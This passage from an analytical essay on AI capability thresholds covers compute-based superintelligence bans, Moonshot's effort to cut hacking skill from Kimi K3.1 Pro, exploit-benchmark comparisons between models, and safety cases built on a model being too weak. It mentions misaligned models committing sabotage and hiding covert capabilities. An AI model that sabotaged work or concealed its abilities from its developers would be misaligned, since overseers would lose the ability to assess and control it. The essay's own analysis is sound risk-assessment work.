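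A ban at this level would not cover a system like (8,0,0), which is dangerous even though people still do nearly everything else better, so it can't replace the domain thresholds. It is meant to prevent a loss of control to machines that outmatch people almost everywhere, a danger that a list of specific misuses might miss.

A ban on superintelligence also has to take effect before a superintelligent machine exists, when nobody can measure the machine's abilities. Supporters of a ban therefore tend to propose limits on training computation instead. A draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's cutoff. The limit is set low as a safety margin, so it would also stop many models that are far from superintelligent.

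### Cutting one ability out of a model

When thresholds are set for separate domains, an attractive remedy is to reduce the one dangerous ability and keep the rest. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more training on hundreds of kinds of task.

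Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this extra training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then gave models recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and counted how often they could use a flaw to run code of their choice. A version trained on the security material succeeded on 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version succeeded on 81 percent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 had scored 33.3 percent.

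Without the cuts, the extra training raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or a sixth. Percentages near 100 can understate a difference in ability, and here the failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. On the S-curve that the ECI uses, the cuts removed a little over a quarter of the gain, so most of it remained by either measure.

The model still did well in general despite the cuts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December the model led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index with 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model available to the public. The version without the cuts has no score on that index, so we can't tell whether the cuts lowered the model's score.

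The result fits Thomson's sampling model quite well. Finding and exploiting a flaw takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it fails. Removing security material leaves those skills in place. A developer who wanted to reduce a model's hacking ability much further might have to give up some of its programming ability, which is much of what customers pay for.

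The experiment probably understates how far hacking can be separated from other abilities. Moonshot started from Kimi K3, which could already exploit a third of the flaws, and cuts to later training can't remove what a model learned earlier. A company that filtered its data from the beginning might get a larger effect. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and restore some of what the developer removed. For such models, the relevant capability profile is the one a determined user could produce with modest extra training.

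Comparisons between models show more independence than the cuts do. When Kimi K3 was released in July, it was only 95 days behind the best proprietary models on the Progress Index. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability that month on 41 flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Someone who knew only its general score would have overestimated its hacking ability.

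The opposite mistake is possible with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight Chinese model. It scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's hacking test, higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it scores lower than Kimi on the general indices. A cutoff between their general scores would catch Kimi and miss DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek is better at hacking. The average made the same mistake in the table of imaginary systems.

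Whether Moonshot's cuts made the model safe enough depends on where the dangerous level is. If it is 85 percent on this test, the cuts were sufficient, but if it is 50 percent, the model is still too dangerous. Moonshot used a relative standard. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard at least concerns the right ability, but it rises whenever a competitor's model improves. It would eventually permit open-weight models with any level of hacking ability, provided that other companies' models reached that level first.

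### Arguing that a model is too weak

Developers often defend a model by arguing that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it, or someone using it, tried. Anthropic's policy says the argument that misaligned systems won't commit sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

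In a partial order, this argument requires the developer to find, for every minimal dangerous profile, at least one ability on which the model falls short. The generalist in the first table is safe because it falls short in biology and hacking, and it would be safe even if it were superb at everything else. Its average is irrelevant, so a developer who shows only that a model is mediocre overall has not ruled out either profile.

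Anthropic's case on biology relies on shortfalls of this kind. In its latest exercise, teams of experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below the higher weapons threshold, but wanted to know what score would have put it above.

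AI models' scores on different abilities are strongly but not perfectly correlated, so one low score does not prove that the rest are low. Suppose a model is exactly average on a general index, and a dangerous ability correlates with the index at 0.8. The chance that the model is at least 1.5 standard deviations above average on that ability is 0.6 percent. With twenty such abilities, independent apart from their link to the index, the chance that at least one is that high is 12 percent. If the correlations are 0.5, the figures are 4 percent and 57 percent. General weakness can therefore be good evidence that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability but poor evidence that it lacks all of them. The calculation also treats models as random draws, although developers deliberately train some to excel at one thing.

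Even when a model falls short in the right ability, the gap has to be larger than the possible error in testing. The generalist is only one level short of each dangerous profile, and a better prompt or a new tool might make up the difference. Anthropic's risk report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale. In February, the company wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like.

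Systems that are harmless alone can also be dangerous together. This couldn't happen on a single scale, where the better of two systems below the threshold is still below it. But suppose someone gives the generalist, at (7,5,6), a narrow hacking tool, at (0,6,0). Taking the better level on each ability gives (7,6,6), which exceeds the dangerous profile (0,6,5). A developer who relies on its model being weak at hacking therefore needs to know what tools and skills its users already have.
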